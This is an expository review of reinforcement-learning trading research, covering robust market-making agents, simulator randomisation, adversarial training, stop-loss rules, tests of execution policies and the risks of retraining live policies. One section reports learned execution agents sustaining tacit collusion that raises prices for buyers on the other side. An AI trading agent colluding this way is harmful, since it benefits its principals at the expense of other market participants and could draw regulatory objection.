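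Chen and colleagues call $\bar\varepsilon$ uncertainty tolerance, because it limits how far the market may depart from the forecast. They call $\delta$ action robustness and interpret it as how conservatively the agent responds within that limit. In their experiments, raising $\delta$ from 0.1 to 1 changed the agent's quotes more than raising $\bar\varepsilon$ from 0.0001 to 4.

The formula suggests that when $\bar\varepsilon$ is close to zero, raising $\delta$ simply adds noise to the forecasts the agent trains on. The best $\lambda$ is then very large, so the soft minimum becomes an ordinary average over the altered copies. A larger $\delta$ scatters those copies more widely, even though the set is nominally tiny. The comparison between the two settings also depends on the ranges tested, because the settings have no common unit.

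### Results in simulated markets

Chen and colleagues trained agents in a stable simulated market based on Apple share data, then tested them there and in five stressed versions of it. The table compares the ordinary agent with the robust agent that had the highest Sharpe ratio on validation data. The ratios are daily, not annualised.

| Test market | Mean daily profit, ordinary / robust | Sharpe ratio, ordinary / robust |
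| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | 1,885 / 1,845 | 38.2 / 47.0 |
| Volatile prices and wide spreads | 1,899 / 1,847 | 12.2 / 14.8 |
| Few orders | 989 / 984 | 31.5 / 41.6 |
| Too many buyers | 2,644 / 2,649 | 16.9 / 28.4 |
| Too many sellers | 2,587 / 2,575 | 12.9 / 23.4 |
| Fewer fills | 429 / 384 | 27.4 / 34.7 |

The robust agent's results were steadier in all six markets, but its average profit was lower in five of them. This is consistent with the robust objective, which includes the inventory penalty as well as profit. When there were too many sellers, for example, the robust agent ended the day with an average of 53 shares, compared with 125 for the ordinary agent.

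Robustness reduced average profit the most, by 10 per cent, when fills became rarer. The agent's set of altered copies does not include that change. The copies vary prices, spreads and the number and size of incoming orders, but they use a fixed formula for the chance that a quote at a given distance is filled.

### Results on four stocks

For the tests on historical data, Chen and colleagues chose two heavily traded stocks, Apple and the more volatile Tesla, and two thinly traded ones, McCormick and the more volatile Twilio. Apple averaged about 43 to 56 buy orders a minute and McCormick fewer than three.

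The first experiment used 144 days of 2019 for training, the next 48 for choosing settings and the last 48 for testing. The second also used 144 days of 2019 for training, but used the 48 trading days up to 28 February 2020 for choosing settings and the 48 from 1 March, which include the Covid crash, for testing.

The baselines were the ordinary learned agent, random quotes, fixed quotes and the Avellaneda–Stoikov model, a classical formula that adjusts quotes to inventory. On Apple in 2020, the formula had a Sharpe ratio of 0.33 and the ordinary agent 1.87. Fixed quotes earned an average profit of 1,277 in that test, more than any learned agent, but their Sharpe ratio was only 0.06, and they lost money in the other seven tests.

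The table shows each agent's Sharpe ratio and mean profit. The researchers chose one robust agent's settings by validation profit and the other's by validation Sharpe ratio.

| Stock and test year | Ordinary agent | Robust, chosen by profit | Robust, chosen by Sharpe ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple 2019 | 0.58 / 197 | 1.52 / 221 | 1.40 / 175 |
| Tesla 2019 | 1.56 / 3,298 | 1.39 / 3,239 | 4.74 / 693 |
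| McCormick 2019 | −0.66 / −94 | −0.64 / −29 | −0.64 / −29 |
| Twilio 2019 | −0.03 / −10 | 0.32 / 73 | 0.50 / 54 |
| Apple 2020 | 1.87 / 419 | 4.55 / 468 | 5.52 / 207 |
| Tesla 2020 | 1.57 / 1,394 | 2.41 / 1,547 | 3.95 / 1,067 |
| McCormick 2020 | −0.73 / −669 | −0.74 / −610 | −0.79 / −721 |
| Twilio 2020 | −0.08 / −74 | 0.43 / 92 | −0.27 / −152 |

The agent with the highest Sharpe ratio in the table, 5.52 for Apple in 2020, earned half the ordinary agent's profit. The agent chosen by profit earned 12 per cent more than the ordinary agent on Apple and raised the Sharpe ratio from 1.87 to 4.55.

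Chen and colleagues conclude that too much robustness can reduce profit in illiquid markets, because the agent misses scarce chances to trade. In 2020, the agents chosen by Sharpe ratio did lose more than the ordinary agent on the two thinly traded stocks, by 8 per cent on McCormick and about twice as much on Twilio. But the agents chosen by profit did better than the ordinary agent on both stocks in both years. Choosing by Sharpe ratio also reduced profit on the liquid stocks, by 79 per cent on Tesla in 2019. How the setting was chosen therefore seems to matter at least as much as liquidity.

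The high Sharpe ratios are probably due in large part to the fill formula, which depends only on a quote's distance from the mid-price. Under the simulation's ordinary settings, a quote 8 cents away has an 82 per cent chance of being filled within a minute, whichever way the price moves. A real buy order that far below the mid-price usually fills after the price has fallen to it, so much of the 8-cent gain is already gone. The tests on historical data use the same kind of formula. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model this adverse selection or competition from other market makers. The set includes neither, however large $\bar\varepsilon$ is.

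It is also unclear whether the improvement on Apple is statistically significant. Chen and colleagues do not say whether the ratios for real stocks are annualised. If they are daily, as in the simulation, the rise from 1.87 to 4.55 is about five standard errors, but 4.55 would be equivalent to an implausible 72 a year. If they are annual, each has a standard error of about 2.3 over 48 days, so the rise could be due to chance. A note under the results refers to significance tests in the appendix, but the appendix contains none.

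### Choosing the setting on validation data

Choosing $\bar\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ by validation results brings back selection bias. If a developer compared 12 equally good settings over 48 days and their results were independent, the best setting's measured annual Sharpe ratio would be about 3.7 above its true value. The actual bias is smaller because the agents behave alike.

Scoring the chosen agent on later test days removes this bias from the reported score, but it doesn't improve the choice itself. In three of the eight tests, the agent chosen by validation Sharpe ratio had a lower test Sharpe ratio than the one chosen by validation profit. For McCormick and Twilio in 2020, the settings chosen by Sharpe ratio did worse in the test than the ordinary agent on both profit and Sharpe ratio, although Chen and colleagues write that settings on the validation frontier (those that no other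 setting beats on both measures) beat the ordinary agent in the test.

Reporting two robust agents also allows a second round of selection. Chen and colleagues compare Apple's best robust Sharpe ratio in 2019, 1.52, with its best in 2020, 5.52, but these figures come from different selection rules. Apple's Sharpe ratio improves under either rule, but on Tesla, the agent chosen by Sharpe ratio had a larger advantage in 2019, the calmer year.

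The validation period can also favour too little robustness, much as the rising market may have favoured agents that held Bitcoin in the FinMMEval entry. Early stopping has the same problem if the developer chooses the stopping point by validation profit. Chen and colleagues' second validation period included the first week of the Covid crash, which may have reduced this problem.

A developer could instead choose the set's size without looking at profit, for example by measuring how far the distribution of market data has moved from each quarter to the next and using the largest move. This avoids selecting on lucky profits but assumes that the next shift will be no larger than past ones.

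### Varying the simulator

Developers can also prepare a policy by varying the simulator, a method called domain randomisation. At the start of each simulated day, the program draws new values for volatility, trading volume, order size and the strength of market impact from ranges the developers have set. If it draws the constant $Y$ in the square-root law from the range 0.3 to 0.7, the order for 1 per cent of daily volume in the earlier example moves the price by 10 to 23 cents.

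Training usually still maximises average reward, now across all the simulated conditions. If half the simulated days are stressed, policy A averages 2 and policy B averages 3, so training selects B. If only a fifth are stressed, it selects A. The developer therefore has to choose how often to simulate each condition as well as which conditions to include. A policy with memory may be able to infer the day's conditions from recent prices and volumes and adapt to them, rather than use one compromise for every market.

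For execution, the developer can also run a TWAP schedule on the same simulated day and reward the policy only for the difference in cost. Both face the same random price movements, so most of the noise cancels. If this reduces the standard deviation of the reward from 75 to 10 cents a share, the developer needs 100 simulated orders instead of 5,625 to measure the average with a standard error of one cent.

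The TWAP schedule runs in a separate copy of the market, so the policy's own impact doesn't change the benchmark. A comparison with the market's VWAP would hide part of that impact, as shown earlier. However, the measured impact is only as accurate as the simulator's impact equation.

Randomisation covers conditions within the chosen ranges, including combinations absent from the historical data. However, drawing each condition independently can make the most dangerous combinations too rare. If four conditions each have a 10 per cent chance of being severe, all four are severe on only one simulated day in 10,000, but in a real crisis they tend to become severe together.

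The set excludes values beyond the ranges and anything the simulator leaves out, such as queue position or rivals who learn to predict the policy. Varying the coefficients also does not correct a wrong equation. For example, if the equation omits the decay of price impact, simulated impact never fades, whatever the value of $Y$.

### Training against an adversary

In adversarial training, the policy trains against an opponent that also learns, as in the market-making games described earlier. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets* (Gao, Lui and Hernandez-Leal, 2021) proposes one such method, RA3-Q. RBC Borealis describes it as two agents learning in the same market. The protagonist tries to earn a high average reward with low variance, and the adversary tries to lower that average and raise the variance.

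RA3-Q is a form of Q-learning that stores its value estimates in tables. It trains several tables in parallel and prefers actions on which they agree. It also adjusts each update so that, approximately, the protagonist maximises

$$E[R]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{Var}[R]$$

where $R$ is the total reward and a negative $\beta$ penalises variance. The policy described earlier that usually earns 2 but occasionally loses 90 has a mean of 1.08 and a variance of about 84. With $\beta=-0.01$ it scores 0.66, so the steady policy that earns 1 every day would win.

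*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets* presents RA3-Q as simpler and requiring less computation than a related algorithm that returns a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither agent can do better by changing only its own. But RA3-Q has no convergence guarantee, so its two agents, a protagonist and an adversary, may cycle through strategies without settling. For example, the protagonist learns to hold shares, the adversary learns to push the price down, the protagonist switches to betting on a fall, and the adversary starts pushing the price up. A developer who stops training during this cycle gets a policy suited to the latest adversary and weak against the next.

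RBC Borealis tested RA3-Q in the ABIDES simulator against RA2-Q, a similar method without an adversary. The table gives the Sharpe ratios in two disturbed markets.

| Disturbance in the test | RA2-Q | RA3-Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained adversary | 0.5269 | 0.9347 |
| Additional random traders | 0.9538 | 1.0692 |

The first comparison favours RA3-Q because it used an adversary from RA3-Q's own training, which RA2-Q had not practised against. The random traders are a fairer test, and against them RA3-Q's advantage was only about 0.12. RBC Borealis gives no margins of error. It also doesn't compare the two in an undisturbed market, so its results don't show how much the added robustness reduces performance there.

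The training covers disturbances that the adversary learns to cause with the actions available to it. It does not cover a rise in exchange fees, a stale price feed or a rival with different actions. The second row is some evidence that the benefit extends beyond the adversary's own behaviour, but only to one kind of disturbance in one simulator.

### Fixed rules that override the policy

A developer can also limit a policy with rules that training cannot change. *Dynamic Multi-Pair Trading Strategy in Cryptocurrency Markets with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lebiedź and Ślepaczuk, 2026) uses such rules in pairs trading. The strategy looks for two cryptocurrencies whose prices usually move together. When the gap between their prices becomes unusually wide, it buys the relatively cheap one and bets against the other, expecting the gap to close.

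Each month, the strategy considers the 100 most heavily traded contracts in one segment of the Binance futures market, which form 4,950 pairs, and picks 20. It measures each gap in standard deviations from its average over the past week. A PPO policy with memory makes the trading decisions, subject to three rules:

- A stop loss closes the trade when the gap reaches a fixed multiple of the threshold for opening one.
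- After a stop loss, the pair stays locked until the gap has returned to its normal level.
- A time limit tightens the stop loss after half a week and closes any trade that is still open after a full week.

Suppose a trade opens when the gap is 2 standard deviations, exits normally at 0 and has a stop-loss at 4. The stop-loss stays at 4 for the first 84 hours, then falls to 2 by hour 126 and reaches 0 at hour 168.

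Lebiedź and Ślepaczuk keep the standard deviation fixed while a trade is open, because a jump in volatility could otherwise hide a loss. If the standard deviation doubled, a gap of 4.5 standard deviations would count as only 2.25 and would not trigger the stop. The average keeps moving, so the strategy can adjust to a new normal level and close the trade even if the expected profit never arrives.

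These rules cover any market change that pushes the gap past the stop or keeps it open for a week, whether or not anything similar occurred in training. Unlike a system that switches between policies, they don't need to recognise a regime. But the strategy checks prices only once an hour and trades at the next hour's opening price, so if the gap jumps from 3 to 7 within an hour, the position closes far beyond the stop at 4. The rules also apply to each pair separately, so limiting the combined loss when many pairs fail at once requires firm-wide trading limits.

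The stop also costs money by closing some trades that would have recovered. Suppose ten trades reach the stop with a loss of 2 each. Without the stop, eight would have recovered to a gain of 2 and two would have lost 12, for a total loss of 8 instead of 20. If only six had recovered and the other four had lost 12, the total loss would have been 36. In this example, the stop saves money on average only when fewer than about 71 per cent of the trades would recover.

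Lebiedź and Ślepaczuk trained the policy on data from 2024 and tested it on data from 2025, where it did better than a version of the strategy that traded by fixed thresholds. They tested the difference in risk-adjusted results by resampling blocks of consecutive data, which preserves short runs of turbulent trading, and found it significant at the 10 per cent level but not at 5 per cent. If learning added nothing, an advantage at least this large would appear by chance in 5 to 10 per cent of such tests.

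The versions with and without a learned policy both used the stop-loss rules, so the comparison mainly measures what learning added and doesn't show how much money the rules saved. Lebiedź and Ślepaczuk list a single training seed, and they count the 20 pairs over 12 months as 240 independent episodes. Pairs that share a currency or fall in the same crash are not independent, so the year provides less evidence than 240 independent episodes would.

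## Tests of learned execution strategies outside their training conditions

Regardless of how a policy was trained, only testing it in new conditions can show how well it performs in them. The table lists the main kinds of test for execution policies, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What changes after training | What usually stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed parameters in one simulator | The numbers in the simulator's equations | The equations |
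| A different simulator | The equations | The absence of real traders |
| Later historical data | Prices, spreads and volumes | The rules for fills and market impact |
| Live trading with a control group | The whole market | Nothing |

### A changed order book model

*Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models*, from November 2025, trains an agent to buy 25 units within ten minutes, where one unit is the size of an average order. Every 25 seconds, the agent can wait or buy either half or all of the volume at the best ask. It observes the remaining time and quantity, the best ask price, and the volumes at the best bid and best ask.

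In the simulator, orders arrive, trade and disappear at random, at rates that depend on how much volume is already waiting at each price. When the volume at the best bid or ask runs out, the model's reference price moves by one tick, the smallest price step, with probability $\theta$. If it moves, the simulator draws a new order book around the new price with probability $\theta^{\text{reinit}}$. The training values, $\theta = 0.7$ and $\theta^{\text{reinit}} = 0.85$, come from data on France Télécom shares traded in Paris between January 2010 and March 2012.

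At these values, the agent had the lowest average implementation shortfall over 20,000 simulated orders. The table gives the cost of the whole order, with a tick of 0.01.

| Strategy | Average cost | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned agent | 0.259 | 0.631 |
| Buy half the best ask at every second step | 0.342 | 0.472 |
| Buy half the best ask at every step | 0.343 | 0.378 |
| TWAP | 0.365 | 0.652 |

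The agent saved 24 per cent compared with the best fixed rule, or about a third of a tick per unit. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the saving is roughly 0.072 to 0.094. The agent's costs also varied more than the rule's, which is unsurprising because the agent's reward ignored risk.

The researchers then varied both probabilities between 0.5 and 1.0 without retraining the agent. They report that it beat the best benchmark across the whole grid, by up to 27 per cent. They give no error margins for these results, but with 10,000 simulations for each comparison and standard deviations like those above, the standard error would be about 2.5 per cent of TWAP's cost. A gain of 27 per cent is too large to be noise alone, though it is probably somewhat overstated because it is the largest of many noisy results.

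The choice of benchmark is a bigger problem. The paper calls TWAP the best benchmark everywhere in the grid, but two of the fixed rules cost less than TWAP at the training values. The grid therefore probably overstates the agent's advantage over the best simple rule, at least near those values.

The grid does contain quite different markets. Immediately after a buyer takes the whole best ask, the expected further change in the mid-price is

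$$\left[\theta(2-\theta^{\text{reinit}})-1\right]\frac{\delta}{2}$$

where $\delta$ is the tick. At the training values, the price falls by about a tenth of a tick. At $\theta=1$ and $\theta^{\text{reinit}}=0.5$, it rises by a quarter of a tick. But over the next 75 events, or about 11 seconds, the price falls back on average almost everywhere in the grid. An agent that had learned to buy, wait for the price to recover and buy again could therefore do well in nearly all of these markets.

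The agent also depends on information that the grid does not change. A version that saw neither the bid volume nor the ask volume, and could only wait or buy the whole best ask, had an average cost of 0.386, worse than TWAP. Adding the ask volume reduced the cost to 0.325, adding the bid volume reduced it to 0.290, and adding the option to buy half the best ask reduced it to 0.259. The simulator contains no spoofers who could manipulate these volumes, and it reacts to the agent's trades the same way as to any other price change.

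### Liquidity that changes during an order

Two studies from 2024 tested agents in simulated markets where the effect of a trade changes over time. They are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much the results depend on the test's design.

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Execution when Liquidity is Time-Varying* (Macrì and Lillo, 2024) uses the Almgren–Chriss model, a standard description of execution costs. In this model, each share sold permanently lowers the price, and the seller also accepts a temporary discount that grows with the size of the trade. The agents sold 20 shares in ten steps, starting at a price of $10. Both kinds of price impact either rose or fell steadily during the order.

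The researchers trained each agent on 10,000 orders with rising impact and 10,000 with falling impact, then tested it on 5,000 orders of one kind. One agent observed only the remaining shares and time, while the other also observed the price. The table shows their gains over TWAP in basis points of the sale proceeds.

| Impact in the test | Agent without the price | Agent with the price |
| --- | --- | --- |
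| Rising | −0.92 | +5.2 |
| Falling | −0.51 | +6.5 |

The average costs reported in the paper imply slightly smaller gains for the second agent, 5.0 and 5.7 basis points. Chance variation among the test orders is a minor concern because the agent's results relative to a fixed schedule varied by less than one basis point from order to order.

The price helps the agent identify which kind of market it is in. If the agent sells two shares in the first step, the price falls by about $0.0006 when impact is rising and $0.0036 when impact is falling. The random part of the price change is only about $0.00001 per step, so the agent can tell the two cases apart almost immediately. A real $10 share with a daily volatility of 2 per cent typically moves by about a cent in one minute, about three times the difference the agent needs to detect. Both kinds of market appeared in training, so this was again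 a test of recognising familiar conditions.

The agent that was given the price beat the schedule that Macrì and Lillo had calculated as optimal for a trader who knew how impact would change. No strategy can beat the true optimum on average, so their schedule can't have been quite optimal for the simulated market. The agent also did better than agents trained only on the kind of market used in the test. Those agents had half as many training orders, and luck in training may also have contributed.

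In another experiment, impact fluctuated randomly around a fixed average, and training and testing used the same process. The agents beat an approximate formula from earlier research by 1.8 to 9.4 basis points. TWAP would have been harder to beat. It sells the same amount in every period, so its expected cost depends only on the average impact. That average was the same as in the constant-impact experiment, where TWAP cost $0.26. The agents that beat the formula by more than 9 basis points had average costs of about $0.32, so they probably did worse than TWAP.

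### An agent that keeps learning

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Optimal Execution Strategies*, Micheli and Monod (2024) called earlier approaches, including Macrì and Lillo's, unsuitable for real-world use because the Almgren–Chriss model leaves out the gradual fading of price impact. In their changing market, the share of a trade's impact that remains after time $t$ is $e^{-\rho t}$, so a larger $\rho$ means faster fading.

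An agent was trained at $\rho=1$ to sell 10 shares in ten trades. It then traded 100,000 more orders while $\rho$ moved steadily to 0.5 in one experiment and to 1.5 in another. The agent kept learning throughout, and its results stayed close to those of the optimal schedule for the current $\rho$.

The experiment has no frozen agent for comparison, but the cost of not adapting follows from the model. With $a=e^{-\rho}$ and one unit of time between trades, the best schedule sells

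$$\frac{10}{2+8(1-a)}$$

shares in the first and last trades, and $(1-a)$ times that amount in each of the eight trades between them. The table compares the schedules.

| $\rho$ | First and last trade | Each trade in between | Extra impact cost if the agent keeps the schedule for $\rho=1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 0.76 | 1.8% |
| 1.0 | 1.42 | 0.90 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 1.22 | 0.95 | 0.7% |

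A trader who never changed the schedule would have lost very little, about 6 basis points of the order's value at $\rho=0.5$. The agent did follow the change in the market, but it had little reason to adapt. It also had to keep experimenting with worse trades to learn, and in live trading clients would pay for those experiments.

### Collusion between execution agents

An execution policy may also trade at the same time as another. Suppose two brokers each have two units of the same share to sell over two steps. Each unit sold lowers the price for everyone selling in that step by 2 cents, and each unit sold in the first step also lowers the price in the second by 3 cents. The table gives each broker's total cost in cents, with broker A's first.

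| | B sells one unit per step | B sells both units at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sells one unit per step | 14 / 14 | 17 / 12 |
| A sells both units at once | 12 / 17 | 16 / 16 |

A and B each save money by selling both units at once, whatever the other does. If both do so, they reach the Nash equilibrium, where each pays 16 cents, although each would pay only 14 cents if both held back. Economists call an outcome supra-competitive when it is better for both sides than this competitive result, and tacit collusion when traders reach it without an agreement.

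In *Deviations from the Nash Equilibrium*, Lillo and Macrì (2024) tested two learning agents outside their training conditions. Policies trained in a market with high price noise kept their supra-competitive behaviour when tested with almost no noise. They were robust in the narrow sense that their behaviour persisted when conditions changed.

Whether the behaviour is desirable depends partly on whose interests count. In the example, the brokers' clients save 4 cents in total, but the buyers on the other side pay 4 cents more. A regulator might object even if both brokers' execution reports look excellent.

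The restraint is also easy to exploit. If a broker that sells immediately meets one that holds back, its cost falls to 12 cents and the other's rises to 17. A test that always pairs the same two policies cannot reveal this weakness. If the policies are also frozen during the test, neither can learn that selling first is cheaper, so the test doesn't show whether the restraint would survive further training.

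A policy can be stable because it fails to react. If it sends the same orders in a crash as on a quiet day, it passes any test that measures only whether its behaviour changes. A useful robustness test must also measure the consequences, such as the client's shortfall and the prices other traders pay.

### Moving to a different simulator

None of the studies above tests a finished policy in another simulator. *A Modular Framework for Reinforcement Learning Optimal Execution* (De Meer Pardo, Auth and Dascalu, 2022) recommends choosing agents that beat benchmarks in as many simulated set-ups as possible, partly because it is hard to say which set-up is most realistic.

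The value of testing a policy in a second simulator depends on how much the two simulators differ. In the Almgren–Chriss market with constant impact, Macrì and Lillo's agents learned something close to TWAP. In Micheli and Monod's market at $\rho=1$, TWAP has an impact cost only 2.1 per cent above the optimum. Moving a TWAP-like policy from the first market to the second would barely test it, even though impact is permanent in the first and fades in the second. Because the gap is so small, the claim that earlier approaches are unsuitable also seems too strong for this case. Micheli and Monod did not run the earlier agents in their market.

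The agent trained in the queue-reactive model would face a harder test in the simulator of Noble and colleagues, where a run of buying affects other orders for minutes afterwards. In the queue-reactive model, order rates depend only on the current book, so the price may recover if the agent waits 25 seconds. After the same wait in the other simulator, the agent might start buying again too soon. If it still beat simple rules there, its advantage would be less likely to come from a peculiarity of the first simulator.

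Good results in several simulators don't show whether the agent can withstand traders who try to exploit it unless at least one simulator contains such traders.

### Bitcoin futures in June 2021

Later historical data contain price movements and order books that nobody wrote into a simulator. Macrì and Lillo describe an early example in which Ning and colleagues (2021) found that a learned policy beat TWAP on seven of nine stocks.

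De Meer Pardo and colleagues trained agents on Binance bitcoin futures, using snapshots of the order book taken every tenth of a second from 1 to 20 June 2021. Each agent had to buy 100 bitcoins in five minutes. It placed its limit orders at the same times as a TWAP schedule, but could choose 80, 100 or 120 per cent of the scheduled quantity. Every 30 seconds, both the agent and the schedule used a market order to buy whatever remained of that period's share.

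The researchers compared a network with memory (LSTM) and a simpler one without it, both trained with PPO. They trained each agent on about five days of data and tested it on roughly the next five. They repeated this twice, each time continuing to train the previous version. They also tested the first version of the simpler network in the later periods without retraining. The table shows the average saving compared with TWAP, in dollars per bitcoin.

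| Test period in June 2021 | LSTM, retrained | Simpler network, retrained | Simpler network, trained once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6–10 | 0.062 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 11–16 | −0.008 | 0.079 | 0.059 |
| 16–20 | 0.042 | 0.109 | 0.057 |

With bitcoin at about $35,000, even the best result saved only $10.87 on a $3.5 million purchase, or 0.03 basis points. De Meer Pardo and colleagues point out that prices in the data moved almost like a random walk, for which TWAP is the best strategy in standard theory. Their agents also had little freedom to depart from TWAP.

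Results for individual orders had standard deviations of 33 to 48 cents per bitcoin. Each test used 10,000 simulated orders, but five days contain only 1,440 separate five-minute periods, so many orders must have overlapped. If the effective sample size is 1,440, the standard error of each average is about one cent. The simpler network's advantage over TWAP is then larger than chance would normally produce, but only under the simulator's assumptions.

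Those assumptions include zero fees and no reaction from other traders. If market orders cost one basis point more in fees than limit orders, the difference is $3.50 per bitcoin. At that difference, the best agent's advantage would disappear if the share of its total quantity bought with market orders were just 3.1 percentage points higher than TWAP's.

The policy trained once did not deteriorate over the two weeks, which is mildly encouraging. The evidence that retraining helps is weaker than it looks in the table. In the second period, the retrained and unretrained versions differed by 2 cents, which is within the noise. In the third they differed by 5 cents, but 16 June is listed in both the training and test periods. Unless the listed dates are wrong, the retrained agent had already trained on part of its test data. The LSTM did not improve steadily with retraining either.

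### Ten US stocks in 2026

*TT-DAC-PS* (Zaznov, Badii and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from historical data but does not replicate the bitcoin study. TT-DAC-PS is an actor-critic agent that keeps two slowly changing estimates of an action's value and uses the lower one, so it is less likely to choose an action because it overestimated its value. The agent must sell one million shares of a US company in 1,000 steps.

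For each of ten stocks, the researchers trained the agent on the first third of the data, used the second third to choose between saved versions, and tested on the rest. Prices and volumes came from Nasdaq records, but the researchers used the Almgren–Chriss model to calculate the effect of the agent's own sales. The table shows the reported shortfalls averaged across the ten stocks. SAC is another actor-critic algorithm. The Almgren–Chriss schedule sells more at the beginning to reduce risk.

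| Strategy | Average shortfall |
| --- | --- |
| TT-DAC-PS | 0.028% |
| SAC | 0.035% |
| Almgren–Chriss schedule | 0.057% |
| PPO | 0.214% |
| VWAP schedule | 0.220% |
| TWAP schedule | 0.221% |

The learned agent beats the Almgren–Chriss schedule by about 3 basis points, and almost half of that comes from one stock, Baker Hughes. The agent's shortfall there was 0.00 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), compared with 0.14 per cent (0.07 to 0.20) for the schedule. On the other nine stocks the intervals overlap or touch. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two strategies are equally good, and comparing them order by order would have been more precise. Zaznov and colleagues claim better average results, not a statistically clear advantage on every stock.

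The comparison with SAC is harder to interpret. The reported standard deviations and intervals imply about 100 test orders per stock for TT-DAC-PS and the fixed schedules, but well over a thousand for SAC and PPO. If the extra orders reused the same stretches of data, the intervals for SAC and PPO are too narrow.

The learned agent probably beat TWAP by a large margin because it sold early while prices were falling. In the Almgren–Chriss model, an even schedule has close to the lowest possible expected impact cost, so TWAP's extra cost must have come mostly from prices falling before it sold. The learned agent could sell up to 1 per cent of the order per step and finish after 100 of the 1,000 steps. An agent that had learned only to sell early would have done well in these tests, but would have lost money relative to TWAP if prices had risen.

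Zaznov and colleagues cite low costs on both rising and falling stocks as a sign of robustness, but they classify each stock by its price change over the whole data set, including the training period. TWAP also cost more than the learned agent on all three stocks in the rising group, which suggests that prices fell on average during those test orders too. A comparison with a rule that always sells the maximum amount would have shown how much of the gain came from speed alone.

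A version of the agent with only one value estimate had a shortfall of 0.47 per cent on Broadcom, compared with 0.12 per cent for the full version. The second estimate may make the policy more reliable, but the paper lists only one random seed, so the difference could also be due to luck in training.

### Aiden and live trading

RBC promotes Aiden, its execution agent, as able to adapt to changing and volatile markets. There appear to be no published independent or controlled live results for Aiden or for other banks' learned execution systems.

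Brokers probably have much of the data needed for such tests. De Meer Pardo and colleagues note that US and EU rules require financial firms to seek good prices for their clients, and that EU rules also require them to monitor their execution quality regularly. But monitoring a policy doesn't show what another strategy would have achieved with the same orders.

A control group matters most when markets are volatile, because trading costs then change for everyone. Suppose a learned policy's average slippage rises from 0.5 to 0.9 cents a share in a turbulent month. If the slippage of the bank's ordinary algorithm rose from 0.7 to 1.5 cents over the same month, the learned policy's advantage grew from 0.2 to 0.6 cents. If the ordinary algorithm's slippage stayed at 0.7 cents, the learned policy is now 0.2 cents worse.

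The bank would also have to assign orders to strategies at random, because clients or traders might otherwise send the easy orders to one strategy and the difficult orders to the other. Randomising within groups of similar stocks and order sizes would make the comparison more precise.

Such a trial needs many orders. In the earlier monitoring example, a desk needed 155 orders to detect a change of 1 cent in slippage against VWAP. Comparing two groups takes about 310 orders in each, because both averages are uncertain. If turbulence doubles the standard deviation of slippage, that rises to about 1,240 in each group. A desk with 50 suitable orders a day would collect 500 per group in a turbulent month of 20 trading days, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 1.6 cents. The real requirement could be higher, because orders on the same day face some of the same market moves.

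A single volatile month would often be too short to show whether a learned policy is better. A bank could combine several such months if it recorded every update to the policy between them. It should also report shortfall against the arrival price, which is noisier than slippage against VWAP but includes the policy's own market impact.

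## Retraining, limits and shutdown in live trading

Live policies need updates, because markets change and developers find mistakes. But an update can make a policy worse, and a faulty update can lose money faster than anyone can react. A firm needs to test each new version before release and set limits that still work when the tests miss a fault.

### How retraining can make a policy worse

Many firms retrain on a rolling window, such as the last 1,000 trading days, so a crisis drops out of the training data after about four years. Suppose an aggressive policy earns 1.2 on an ordinary day and loses 30 on a crisis day, while a cautious one earns 1 and loses 5. If the window contains 20 crisis days, the cautious policy has the higher average, 0.88 against 0.58. Once those days drop out, the aggressive policy has the higher average, 1.2 against 1, so retraining favours it.

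An expanding window, which keeps all past data, only delays this. The 20 crisis days become a smaller share of the data, and once the data cover more than ten years without another crisis, the aggressive policy has the higher average again. The developer could give crisis days a fixed weight, much as FR-LUX weights its four regimes equally, but would still have to choose that weight, and one or two crises are too few to estimate how often crises occur.

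If training continues from the existing network, updates on data from calm markets also change the weights that produced its behaviour in a crisis. The policy may lose that behaviour, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Retraining also changes a policy's performance at random. Suppose the true average slippages of policies trained with different seeds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 cents a share, and the current policy is 0.2 cents better than average. Even in an unchanged market, a new policy then has an 84 per cent chance of being worse. Testing reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If none of twelve monthly candidates is better than the current policy, and each independent test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding an improvement, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one candidate passes.

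An update can also improve average performance while making some orders more expensive. Suppose costs fall by 0.1 cents a share on the 95 per cent of orders that are in heavily traded stocks, and rise by 1.5 cents a share on the rest. The average cost falls by 0.02 cents a share, but a client who trades only small companies is much worse off.

Errors in the surrounding software can make a policy trade badly even when its network is sound. If training divided price changes by a standard deviation of 0.1, and the live system still divides them by an older value of 0.2, every input is half as large as it should be. The policy may then trade in a turbulent market as if it were calm.

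### A comparison with and without retraining

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading* (Wang and Zhang, 2021) compares policies trained once with policies retrained during the test. The paper is dated June 2021 but did not appear online until September 2026. The agents traded 20 large US stocks, and their reward was the daily change in portfolio value. Wang and Zhang trained them on data from 2000 to 2018 and tested them on 2019 and 2020. For the retrained versions, they split the test period into slices and, before each slice, retrained each agent on all earlier data.

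| Algorithm | Annual return, trained once / retrained | Sharpe ratio, trained once / retrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A2C | 20.5% / 29.8% | 0.82 / 0.99 |
| PPO | 27.9% / 32.2% | 1.09 / 1.30 |
| DDPG | 55.5% / 29.8% | 1.38 / 1.09 |
| TD3 | 42.0% / 41.9% | 1.37 / 1.27 |
| SAC | 39.0% / 40.4% | 1.33 / 1.28 |

Wang and Zhang count SAC among the algorithms that retraining improved, but its Sharpe ratio fell slightly. The Sharpe ratio rose for two of the five algorithms and fell for three, and the average change was close to zero.

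The differences could easily be noise. A Sharpe ratio measured over two years has a standard error of about 0.7. Even if the daily returns of an agent's two versions had a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their ratios would have a standard error of about 0.3, as large as the biggest change in the table. Wang and Zhang acknowledge that they tested only one period and did not report how results vary between runs, although such agents are sensitive to the random seed.

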